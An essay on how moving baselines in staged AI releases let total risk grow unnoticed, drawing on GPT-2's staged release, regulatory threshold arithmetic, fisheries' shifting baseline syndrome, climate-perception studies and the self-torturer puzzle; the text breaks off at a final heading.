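# Shifting baselines in staged AI deployment decisions

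## What a baseline is and how small steps add up unseen

People usually decide whether to release an AI system by estimating what it would change. The baseline is the state of affairs they measure that change against. Developers mostly release AI in stages, and each stage changes the world a little. When people use that changed world as the baseline for the next decision, every step can look small while the total change keeps growing. A company or a regulator may then approve, in stages, a change that it would have refused if asked to approve it all at once.

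GPT-2 is an early example of a staged release, and it is well documented in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. When the AI company OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company had four versions but published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

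Before that last step, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's outside partners, tested how credible people found the output. They took 300 news stories from each of the three larger versions, all continuing the first sentence of the same New York Times article, and had 200 people per version read one story each. The readers rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, and the ratings went into a score from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the May model, 6.72 for the August model and 6.91 for the full model. The results made OpenAI "more inclined to release the 1.5B model", because the gain over the August version seemed low.

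In the survey, the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the May model, a statistically significant difference, but only 0.19 points higher than the August model, which could have been due to chance. Both figures are correct, but OpenAI based its argument on the comparison with the August model.

A few months earlier, OpenAI had looked at a comparison between GPT-2's articles and real ones from the New York Times. It reported in August that, in one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for the newspaper's. Findings like these made it more cautious about releasing language models. The baseline wasn't the only difference between the two studies, since a person had selected some of the samples in the earlier one. Still, no release of GPT-2 could change the newspaper's score, whereas each release gave the next one a more capable predecessor to be compared with.

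This doesn't show that publishing GPT-2 was a mistake. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse after nine months, and it published all three scores together, so any reader could compare the first with the last. But the early stages made the last one easier to justify. Solaiman and colleagues argue that OpenAI could no longer rely on secrecy, because it had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, and motivated people could replicate the rest.

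### Fixed and moving baselines, marginal and absolute risk

A fixed baseline is tied to a date or a described state, so later deployments do not change it. A moving baseline resets to the current situation at each decision, so it includes the effects of earlier deployments. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes much the same distinction for AI. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems and might include only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it moves whenever a more dangerous model is released.

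Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds relative to a stated baseline. Absolute risk is the total level of risk, regardless of its cause. As an example of a limit on absolute risk, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. That limit does not depend on how safe last year's aircraft were. Their example of a possible limit for AI is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not increase by more than some number of percentage points. This caps the total likelihood if the increase is measured from a fixed state, but only the size of each step if it is measured from the present.

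Marginal risk can be measured against a fixed baseline or a moving one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a fixed baseline, the risk without any use of large language models, which it estimates from historical rates and case studies before working out what the models add. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use or under discussion, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The last two move as new models come out.

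A release can be measured both against its predecessor and against an absolute standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, the model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also places Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack capability, which OpenAI defines by what a model can do, regardless of what its predecessor could do.

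### Two senses of staged deployment

"Staged deployment" can mean releasing one system in steps. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines staged release as making a system available gradually over a set period, with the time between stages used for monitoring and research on harms, and gives GPT-2 as its example. GPT-2 wasn't quite one system released in steps, because OpenAI released a different-sized version at each stage. OpenAI's later language models GPT-3 and InstructGPT fit the description better, because they began as private tests with a small group of users.

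The phrase can also mean releasing a succession of more capable systems, each informed by experience with the last. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that gradual release gives society time to adapt. The company has some evidence that it learns this way. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a limited internal trial in which a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, then wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

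The same policy document presents GPT-2 as a product of an older outlook that treated systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who co-wrote the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way" (Fortune, 2025). The 2019 report partly supports him, since it describes using findings from smaller models to guide decisions about larger ones, which sounds much like iterative deployment.

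The two senses differ, though, in how they affect baselines. OpenAI already had the largest GPT-2 in February 2019 and could compare the last stage with the first at any time. In May it published sample outputs from all four versions. A company that releases successive systems cannot make this comparison, because the tenth does not exist when it decides on the first. The series has no known end, so nobody can approve or refuse all of it in advance. Time to adapt also has a drawback here, because people who have adapted to one system have a new idea of what is ordinary when the next arrives.

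OpenAI has written that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift at some point, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. Someone has to keep track of the total upsides and downsides to notice such a shift.

### Ten acceptable releases

Suppose a regulator scores risk in points, and its only rule is that no release may add more than 2 points to the risk that exists on the day of the decision. Ten releases follow, and each adds 1.5 points. The regulator measures correctly, applies the rule honestly and approves all ten, so risk ends up 15 points higher than it began.

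A second regulator allows at most 10 points above the original state. It approves six releases, which bring the total to 9 points, and refuses the seventh, which would bring it to 10.5. The table shows how each rule would treat selected releases in the same series if every release went ahead.

| Release | Points added | Total above the original state | Limit of 2 points per release | Limit of 10 points in total |
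|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | pass | pass |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | pass | pass |
| 6 | 1.5 | 9.0 | pass | pass |
| 7 | 1.5 | 10.5 | pass | refuse |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15.0 | pass | refuse |

The per-release rule permits a total increase of up to 2*n* points after *n* releases, so the total has no limit as long as releases continue. The rule also treats the same change differently depending on how a developer divides it among releases. One release that adds 6 points fails, while four releases that add 1.5 points each pass and reach the same total. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, uses the term "risk creep" for this kind of gradual escalation. More exactly, risk creep is the growth of total risk through many additions, each too small to cross a limit on single additions.

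The developer of the seventh release has a fair complaint against the fixed limit. Its system adds exactly as much risk as each of the six before it, and the regulator refuses it only because of what others did earlier. A fixed limit caps the total risk, so somebody has to decide how to divide the permitted amount among developers. It could be first come, first served, but it is hard to see why the earliest systems should have priority.

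Risk grows faster if the allowance is a percentage. If each release increases the existing risk by 5%, risk more than doubles by the fifteenth release and reaches about 2.65 times its starting level (1.05²⁰) by the twentieth. The steps also grow in size. If risk starts at 10 points, the first release adds 0.5 points and the twentieth adds about 1.26, although both are "5% more than now". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as a baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". That holds where the acceptable increase scales with the risk already present. If the allowance is a constant number of points, growth is linear, which is slower but still has no upper limit.

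So far the regulator could see every step. Now suppose its tests cannot detect a change smaller than 2 points. It compares each of the ten releases with the one before it and finds no difference each time. If it compared the tenth release with the original state, it would find a change of 15 points. Even comparing a release with the one two before it would have been enough, since two steps add up to 3 points.

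Stricter rules also fail when tests miss small differences. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The baseline moves, but the rule allows no increase in danger, so with accurate measurement each new system is at least as safe as the last. If tests miss differences under 2 points, all ten releases would pass that rule too.

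The GPT-2 survey is a mild real example of the same thing. The difference between one pair of neighbouring models was not significant, but the difference over the longer comparison was. However, the step from the May model to the August model was large enough to detect by itself. Kreps and McCain expected that more respondents would have made the non-significant difference significant too, so a test that finds no difference may just have too small a sample.

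### How a baseline comes to move

Sometimes a written rule resets the baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) covers models whose parameters anyone can download, and it bases the safeguards for each release on how capable the model is compared with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them requires the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them goes through a lighter process. As closed models improve, a model whose ability hasn't changed moves from the strict category to the lighter one without anyone amending the rule. Some companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards, also include comparisons with whatever else is available.

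A baseline can move even when no rule moves it, because people forget the earlier state. Fisheries scientists call this shifting baseline syndrome. People take the conditions they first knew as normal and so underestimate long-run change. In the example above, an assessor who joins the regulator after the fifth release will see only 7.5 points of growth by the tenth, because she takes the 7.5 points added before she joined as normal.

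The unaffected comparison group can also disappear. Many AI risk studies measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with a stated set of other tools, such as internet search. These studies need a control group that works without AI. Once AI has changed how everybody searches, learns and works, researchers can still recruit such a group, but its members no longer represent people as they were before the first release.

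Baselines can shift without anyone breaking a rule or any AI system deceiving its testers. Some of these shifts are easier to remedy than others. A regulator can quickly rewrite a rule, and good records make up for poor memories, but a lost comparison group can't be replaced unless somebody measured it while it existed.

### Why decision-makers use moving baselines

The usual case for marginal risk starts from the difficulty of estimating absolute risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have empirical data and understand how things fail. For the most advanced AI, there is little historical data, failures may take new forms, and harm depends on how society responds. Koessler and colleagues, who favour limits on absolute risk in principle, accept that present estimates are too unreliable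 to settle decisions. *MARIA* (2025), a method for assessing AI systems when no true answers are available to check them against, is based on the judgement that absolute thresholds are "rarely workable in practice". It is far easier to test two systems side by side and report the difference.

A comparison with the present also isolates the effect of one decision. If ten free tools already give a piece of dangerous advice, withholding it from an eleventh protects few people, and a rule that holds the eleventh developer responsible for the whole danger gives it little information about the effect of its own choice. Competition is another reason to compare with the present. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report says that fixed historical standards offer consistency and clear benchmarks but could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

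Absolute risk is difficult to estimate, which is a good reason to measure differences in risk instead. It is a weaker reason to measure them only from the present, because they can also be measured from an earlier state that has been described. Comparing with the present shows the effect of a single choice, which is reasonable to want to know, but it doesn't show the combined effect of all the choices. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* takes roughly this position, saying that comparing a new model with other available models can be valuable as long as it is not the only comparison. While an older system can still be tested, adding a comparison with it need not take much extra work. In the GPT-2 survey, it took another 200 respondents.

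## Fisheries: evidence that people forget earlier conditions

Pauly (1995) named shifting baseline syndrome in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that fisheries scientists judge a fish stock (the population that a fishery draws on) against its condition when their careers began. By the time the next generation starts work, the stock has shrunk, and the new scientists use the smaller stock as their baseline. Each generation therefore sees only part of the loss. Recovery targets then fall with the stock, because scientists aim to restore what they remember.

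Suppose a fish stock of 1,000 tonnes shrinks by 30% during each of three successive generations of scientists, to 700 tonnes, then 490, then 343. Each generation reports a 30% decline, but the stock has lost about two-thirds of its original weight. If the third generation restores everything lost in its own time, the stock returns to 490 tonnes. Those scientists could honestly call this a full recovery, even though the stock is less than half its original size.

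Legislators can write the same mistake into law. An article in The Solutions Journal describes many cases in which the law requires a fish population to return to its level of, say, 20 years earlier, when fishing had already depleted it. Such a target is a fixed baseline that further fishing doesn't lower, but meeting it doesn't restore the fish lost before the chosen date.

Some accounts trace the idea further back, to *Design With Nature* (1969), in which the landscape architect Ian McHarg compared the modern landscape with the one on which ancient people lived. McHarg used a very old baseline, but Pauly's point was about why trained people stop using them. The researchers who later tested that point cite Pauly.

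The anecdotes in the title of Pauly's paper are accounts of past abundance that are missing from official statistics. He thinks scientists should use them. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, he complained that many fisheries scientists dismiss information about the past as anecdotal, although anyone who wants to fight the loss of memory has to rely on it.

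Fisheries scientists have reason to be wary of anecdotes, which can be badly wrong, and managers who rely on them may do real damage. Most modern stock assessments also account for fishing before good data began, either by including historical catches or by estimating how far the stock had already fallen. Pauly's description may therefore fit how fisheries scientists think better than the methods they now use. It was also only an argument, and ten years later it was widely accepted but nobody had tested it quantitatively.

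### Three generations of fishers

Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published such a test in 2005, with fishers instead of scientists. They surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs.

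Part of this gap reflects differences in experience rather than memory. A 70-year-old fisher has had more time than a 25-year-old to land a record catch and to see a fishing ground fail. The young fishers' catches really were smaller, so they may have described their own lives correctly. The evidence for Pauly's claim is that few of them appreciated that large species had ever been common, or that sites near the shore had ever been productive, although people who remembered this were still around to ask. The young fishers had also seen losses themselves, and the team found no evidence that the rate of loss had slowed for them compared with older generations.

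Other surveys found similar differences. In *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, older fishers tended to report a larger relative decline since 1970 than younger ones did. Asking everyone about the same period partly corrects for differences in career length, although young fishers can know about 1970 only secondhand.

*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73% of the older fishers who used beach seines (nets hauled in from the shore) recognised one species of shark as overexploited. Beginners believed that it was naturally rare there, so they didn't see its scarcity as a loss. The fishers had also gradually changed what they fished for, until species they had once ignored or kept for bait became their main catch.

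*Telling the same story* compares fishers' knowledge with landing data (records of what boats bring ashore) in a village on Brazil's southeastern coast. Both sources show less valuable species replacing large, valuable ones. The change did not appear in a common index, the average position of the landed fish in the food chain, which had not declined.

Catch records and fishers' memories can also suggest opposite trends. In a lagoon system in northwestern Mexico, *An interdisciplinary approach* found that catch volumes of some large fish had risen by 225% in 13 years, while the fishers' answers implied a 57% fall in the maximum weight of a catch over four decades. Only fishers over 55 perceived a drastic decline in the population. Catches can rise while a population falls if people fish harder, so a manager who had only the catch volumes might have missed a decline.

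### Fifty years of trophy fish

These surveys would be much weaker evidence if the fish had always been scarce and the old fishers were exaggerating. In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan checked the fish themselves, using photographs of catches from Key West, Florida. Large charter boats there take up to 75 passengers out to the reefs. After each trip the crews hung the biggest fish on a board, and a professional photographer took pictures of them between 1956 and 1985. Two of the same companies still operated in 2007, so McClenachan photographed their catches too. The boards were still the same height, so she used them as a scale to measure 1,275 fish, then estimated their weights from their lengths.

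| Period | Fish measured | Mean length (cm) | *Epinephelus* groupers | Snappers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1960 | 424 | 91.7 | 110 | 70 |
| 1965–1979 | 400 | 90.0 | 44 | 65 |
| 1980–1985 | 41 | 59.5 | 0 | 9 |
| 2007 | 410 | 42.4 | 6 | 286 |

The average weight of fish caught fell 88%, from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg, mostly because people caught different kinds of fish. Snappers of less than 40 cm replaced groupers of the genus *Epinephelus*, which had averaged 135 cm in the late 1950s. Sharks were an exception, because the average length of the sharks themselves fell from 195 cm to 91 cm.

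The average length barely changed between the first two periods, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the number of *Epinephelus* groupers on the boards fell by more than half, and their share of the weight fell from 66% to 33%. Other large fish, such as jacks and permit, replaced them, so someone in 1979 who tracked only the average length would not have noticed the groupers' decline.

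The comparison has weak points. The sample from the early 1980s contains only 41 fish. By 2007 the authorities had also banned catching two of the largest grouper species, which would lower the average size even if the reef still held plenty of them. McClenachan therefore repeated the analysis without protected species and still found a significant decline. Her 2007 photographs came only from January and August. August fish tended to be smaller, but they made up only 45 of the 410 fish.

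The price of a trip showed no significant trend. Passengers paid $40 to $48 a day throughout, in 2007 dollars. The number of trips and the number of passengers per trip did not change significantly between 1982 and 2006 either. McClenachan takes this as a sign of a shifted baseline among anglers, who kept paying the same for much smaller fish.

That may be right, but she had no record of what the passengers expected. They may have been paying mainly for a day at sea. They could also enjoy a small contest, in which the passenger with the largest fish customarily won a pool of money. The baseline for that prize moves, because each fish is compared only with the others caught that day. Someone would win whether the largest was a two-metre shark or a modest snapper, and the contest would stay just as exciting while the reef emptied.

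The photographs are better evidence of how much the starting date matters. An earlier analysis of the same reefs covered 1979 to 1996 and found several stocks at constant low levels. Those figures alone could suggest that the stocks were stable, but McClenachan's longer series suggests that many of the declines happened before 1979. She found a similar pattern in research on green turtles. Assessors always estimated that nesting populations monitored for at least 40 years were below 40% of their historical numbers, while their estimates for populations with shorter records varied widely.

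McClenachan's earliest photographs, from 1956, were taken after decades of commercial fishing. Crews had fished for reef sharks around the Keys in the 1930s and 1940s, and for large groupers since at least the 1880s. She concludes that undisturbed reefs held far more large fish than those photographs imply.

### What would count as forgetting

A convincing test of whether people forget earlier conditions needs evidence about both the fish and people's beliefs. The photographs document only the fish, and most of the surveys have stronger evidence about beliefs. *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth, Rist and colleagues, 2009) explains why both are needed, using cases of farmland birds in Britain and bushmeat hunting in Gabon and Equatorial Guinea.

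There are two kinds of forgetting. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change forget the earlier state and believe that things were always as they are now. To show either kind, a researcher needs evidence that conditions changed, and must then check whether the changes people perceive match that evidence. Differences between older and younger people are informative only after both steps.

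In a hypothetical village, annual counts show that the number of nesting pairs of one bird species fell from 100 to 40. If older residents remember about 100 pairs and younger ones think there were always 40, the village shows generational amnesia. An older resident who also thinks there were always 40 shows personal amnesia.

Without the counts, we can't tell whether the older residents are right or are remembering one exceptional spring. If the true number was always about 40, the decline they report is what psychologists call a memory illusion, the recollection of a change that never happened. A researcher who only compares age groups can just as easily make the opposite error. If everyone says 40, the researcher will find no difference between the groups and may conclude that people remember the earlier number correctly, even if everyone has forgotten it.

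This is why a belief about the past proves nothing unless it can be compared with a record that is independent of the people whose memory is in question. That record could be an official count from 1970, but not an average of older residents' recollections.

People who know the same things can also give different answers. *Fishers' Perceptions of Fishing Dynamics and Socio-environmental Threats in Coastal Protected Areas*, a recent study of northeastern Brazil, treats perceptions as interpretations that people form from their circumstances, and warns against confusing them with knowledge. Two fishers might agree about how many fish there used to be and still disagree about whether the stock is in trouble.

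Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, 25 years after Pauly's paper, that there was still little empirical evidence for the syndrome, despite growing recognition of it. They added evidence by using large online questionnaires to ask the public about long-term changes in 10 British bird species, and looked at how the syndrome affected people's views on which birds needed conservation.

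There is least evidence about the people most relevant to approval decisions, the professionals who assess stocks and set targets. Pauly wrote about them, but researchers have mostly tested fishers and the public. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, which concerns people who monitor and manage birds, notes that previous case studies suggested the syndrome may not occur in management, despite evidence of it elsewhere.

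The fisheries evidence might not apply to AI regulators, because professionals keep records and can look things up. A regulator who joined after the fifth release could read the test results from before the first. The evidence makes it plausible that such a person would underestimate the total change, but it doesn't show that this is usual among people who have good records. It gives a stronger reason to expect the wider public to underestimate the change, and the public's tolerance may influence what regulators and companies feel able to do.

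### When unusual things stop seeming unusual

If baselines shifted only when older people retired, forgetting would hardly affect a series of AI releases that lasted five or ten years. Research on the weather suggests that some baselines shift much sooner.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied how often people mention the weather on Twitter. They collected 2.18 billion posts by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of weather words to identify the relevant posts and checked a sample of 6,000 by hand. They compared the number of weather posts in each county and week with how far the temperature departed from that county's average for the same week in 1981–1990.

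People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but their interest depended on recent experience. In the coldest quarter of the data, weeks 3°C colder than the reference period attracted extra comment at first, but no longer did after more than five years of such weeks. Interest in unusual heat seemed to fade even faster, although that estimate was less precise.

From the cold-weather data, the researchers worked out which past years people were implicitly using for comparison. They describe this baseline as a weighted average of the temperatures between two and eight years earlier:

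$$B_y = \sum_{k=2}^{8} w_k T_{y-k}, \qquad \sum_{k=2}^{8} w_k = 1.$$

Here $B_y$ is the temperature that people treat as normal in year $y$, $T_{y-k}$ is the temperature $k$ years earlier, and $w_k$ is the weight of that earlier temperature. Temperatures from two to four years earlier have the most weight.

The formula has a striking consequence. Suppose the temperature rises by a steady amount $r$ each year. The gap between this year's temperature and the baseline is then

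$$T_y - B_y = r\sum_{k=2}^{8} k\,w_k.$$

The sum on the right is the average age of the years people compare with. If that average is four years and the climate warms by 0.05°C a year, the gap is 0.2°C. It's still 0.2°C after 80 years, when the total warming has reached 4°C. The gap people notice therefore reflects how fast the climate is warming, not how much it has warmed in total.

Moore and colleagues applied their moving baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate this century under a high-emissions scenario. The warming became very large relative to 1981–2010, but stayed only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline. Because temperatures vary naturally from year to year, 26% of years on average were cooler than people would have expected.

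Although people stopped remarking on unusual temperatures, the researchers found no evidence that they had adapted in the sense of suffering less. To test for adaptation, they used software to score how positive or negative posts were, looking only at posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual heat and cold made these posts more negative, and this continued after five to ten years of exposure, well beyond the point when people stopped remarking on the temperature.

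A fall in complaints after a gradual AI release doesn't by itself show that society has adapted. People may have learned to deal with the change, or it may still be harming them but no longer surprise them. Supporting the argument that gradual release gives society time to adapt therefore requires a separate measure of harm, as Moore and colleagues had.

The Twitter study is not quite evidence of forgetting, because someone who no longer posts about mild winters may still remember that winters used to be colder. The researchers also inferred the effect of repeated exposure from differences among counties, without following the same people for 15 years. They studied only average temperatures, and they suggest that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. The same might be true of a sudden disaster involving AI.

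A baseline of two to eight years does not look especially short by the standards of AI. The last version of GPT-2 came out nine months after the first, so people who judged it as they judged the weather would still have been comparing it with a world that had no version of GPT-2. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor uses a baseline that moves faster than the one Moore and colleagues found in ordinary people.

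### Showing a trend as yes or no

People might notice gradual change more easily if it is presented differently. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, using an imaginary town known for its cold winters and lake skating. They randomly divided 799 participants into two groups. One group saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw a graph showing whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the graphs in pairs so that the trend over time was equally strong in both.

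People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, reports a moderate difference in perceived impact of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). The difference also appeared in a replication with 440 people, in a control experiment where the temperature graph included a trend line, and in an experiment with real lake and temperature records.

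A second experiment, with 398 people, helps to explain this. The researchers generated all the data with a constant rate of change, so neither kind of graph contained a changepoint, a moment when the pattern shifts abruptly. When asked, 73% of those who saw the lake graph still believed there was one, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. People who thought they saw a changepoint also rated the impact of climate change higher.

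Liu and colleagues then built a statistical model that does the same task. For each year, it calculates how probable the data would be if one pattern held before that year and another after it. A slow rise in temperature can look like ordinary variation around an average, so no single year stands out. A lake either freezes or does not, and when frozen winters become scarce, the model tends to treat this as a change in the underlying chance of freezing. The model therefore produced sharper peaks at particular years for the lake data, even though it followed the rules of probability correctly.

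The yes-or-no graph made people take the trend more seriously, partly by giving them the false impression that the change had happened in a sudden jump. That may be acceptable in a public information campaign, but it would be worse for a regulator, who might look for the cause of a jump that never happened. The thresholds that AI companies set for dangerous capabilities also turn a gradually rising ability into a yes or a no. They may well make a change harder to overlook, but crossing one doesn't mean that the latest model made an unusually large advance.

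### Judging other people's conduct

Research on ethics seems at first to offer the closest parallel to an approval decision. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman described four laboratory studies in which participants checked other people's estimates. They reported that participants were more likely to accept dishonest estimates when the dishonesty grew gradually than when it appeared all at once. The worry about staged deployment is almost exactly the same, with model releases in place of estimates.

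It would be unwise to rely on the 2009 paper. Harvard University, Gino's employer at the time, later found that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Those findings don't show that the 2009 results are false, but they give readers less reason to trust data they cannot check. Without an independent replication, the paper's claim is best treated as a hypothesis, and the case for shifting baselines does not depend on it.

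Experiments by David Levari and colleagues, published in 2018, complicate this evidence. The researchers showed people a long series of dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked them to pick out the blue ones. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral ones as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject harmless ones.

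In these experiments the standard became stricter as the problem shrank, whereas in the fisheries it became looser as the problem grew. Both results make sense if people judge a case largely by comparing it with what they have seen recently. A moving baseline therefore doesn't always favour the developer. If each AI system caused fewer serious incidents than the last, reviewers might start to treat minor faults as serious and refuse a system they would once have welcomed.

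Levari and colleagues also warned some participants about the effect, and told and paid them to be consistent, but the shift still occurred. Their task involved quick judgements in a laboratory, and a review board has more time, but the result is a reason to doubt that telling assessors about shifting baselines will be enough. Showing them some cases from the first year again would probably help more.

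## The self-torturer: acceptable steps with an unacceptable total

The young fishers in the previous section misjudged a change partly because they had not seen how it began. But someone who remembers the start and knows where a series of steps leads can still find a good reason to take each one. Philosophers have argued about such cases since antiquity, and the oldest concerns a heap of sand.

Ten thousand grains of sand in a pile make a heap. Taking away one grain cannot turn a heap into something else. So 9,999 grains make a heap, and so do 9,998, and by the same reasoning so does a single grain. A sorites argument (*soros* is Greek for heap) moves like this from a clear case to an absurd one by steps that each seem too small to matter. If $H(n)$ means that a pile of $n$ grains is a heap, the argument has a first case, a step premise and a conclusion:

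$$H(10{,}000)$$

$$H(n) \rightarrow H(n-1)\quad\text{for every } n > 1$$

$$\therefore\ H(1)$$

Getting from the first line to the last takes 9,999 applications of the step premise, each an ordinary inference. The conclusion is false, so either a premise or the reasoning must be wrong, and most philosophers reject the step premise. But rejecting it seems to imply that there is some number at which one grain makes the difference, and nobody can find that number. Some accept that the number exists and think we can't know it. Others think "heap" is too vague for any particular number to mark the boundary, but that the premise is still false as a general claim. A smaller group keeps the premise and denies that we may chain such inferences indefinitely. On all these views, a person can examine each step, find nothing wrong with it, and still be wrong to accept the conclusion.

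### Quinn's device

The sorites argument concerns only the meaning of a word. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) uses a similar series to pose a problem about what to do. A man wears a portable medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between any setting and the next. Each week he may freely try out and compare settings before the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays there or advances by one setting. Each advance earns him $10,000, but he can never go back to a lower setting.

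He knows from his experiments that if he advances every week, he will reach setting 1,000 after a little over 19 years, with $10 million and in so much pain that he would gladly give up the whole fortune to return to 0. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. The standard theory of rational choice forbids such circular preferences because it requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

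The case is a puzzle because the man does not seem confused. Most people would take $10,000 for a change they couldn't feel, and most would refuse any sum for a life of agony. Quinn thought the man's predicament was common, since we like to eat but also care about our appearance, and no single meal makes a visible difference.

Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that the man must decide at each setting whether the money makes up for the extra pain. He could know exactly where unbearable pain begins and still wonder whether to take the next payment, so the case is not just a sorites argument about the word "unbearable".

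### Why "no worse than the last setting" does not carry over

Suppose, to simplify, that the man can tell two settings apart only if they differ by at least 50. Setting 49 feels the same to him as setting 0, and setting 50 feels the same as setting 49, but setting 50 feels different from setting 0. Every setting can therefore feel the same as the next one even though settings further apart feel different.

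The example also shows that settings 49 and 50 differ, which he can detect by comparing each with 0 but not by comparing them with each other. Quinn wanted a version with increments so small that even comparison with a third setting would reveal no difference, but Tenenbaum and Raffman prove that no such version exists. If comparison with a third setting never revealed a difference between neighbours, any setting that felt the same as 1 would also feel the same as 0. Setting 2 feels the same as 1, so it would feel the same as 0. Setting 3 feels the same as 2, so it would too, and so on up to 1,000, where agony would feel the same as no current at all.

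A little arithmetic shows what is at issue in the replies to Quinn. Let $V(i)$ be the value that the man places on his whole situation at setting $i$, pain and money together. Then

$$V(1000)-V(0)=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\bigl[V(i)-V(i-1)\bigr].$$

He prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so the left side is negative. At least one term on the right must then be negative too, so at some step the payment doesn't make up for the harm. Someone who places all the settings on one scale of value therefore can't prefer every advance and also prefer the start to the end. A philosopher has to either explain why one of the man's preferences between neighbouring settings is mistaken or give up the scale.

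The ban on going back prevents a different kind of loss. If the man could buy his way back, he would hand over his $10 million at setting 1,000, and perhaps his savings as well, to return to 0. He would then have the same reasons to start advancing again. Philosophers call a person who can be exploited this way a money pump. Under the ban he can't buy relief, so he has to avoid reaching the bad settings.

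### Choosing where to stop in advance

Quinn's own answer was that the man should choose an acceptable stopping point before he starts and then keep to it. He might choose setting 25, where he would have $250,000 and negligible discomfort. But when he reaches 25, setting 26 feels the same and pays another $10,000, and he could stop there instead. On the usual theory, a rational person doesn't give up something that he would prefer, all things considered, to have. Quinn's answer requires an earlier decision to outweigh a present preference, so he had to reject that part of the theory.

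Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* also separates what the man prefers from what he ought to do. Portmore grants that advancing always satisfies the man's preferences best, but denies that the man always ought to advance.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that the man should keep to his plan of stopping at setting 25 because he can expect to regret dropping it. The reasoning that would take him to 26 would apply again at every later setting, so he can expect to go all the way to 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why a rational person should expect that. He knows that the last setting is unacceptable, so he has good reason to think that he will stop before it. If he stops at 26, he ends up with more money and no noticeable extra pain, and it is hard to see why going past 25 was irrational. They make the same objection to Duncan MacIntosh, who proposed picking a stopping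 point at random within a region known to be safe.

A small departure from a plan can turn out well. But how far someone would go on departing from it is a factual question, and his own conduct is evidence about the answer. If he has just dropped one plan for a reason that will be equally good next week, he should be less confident that he'll keep to the next one.

### Are the steps really harmless?

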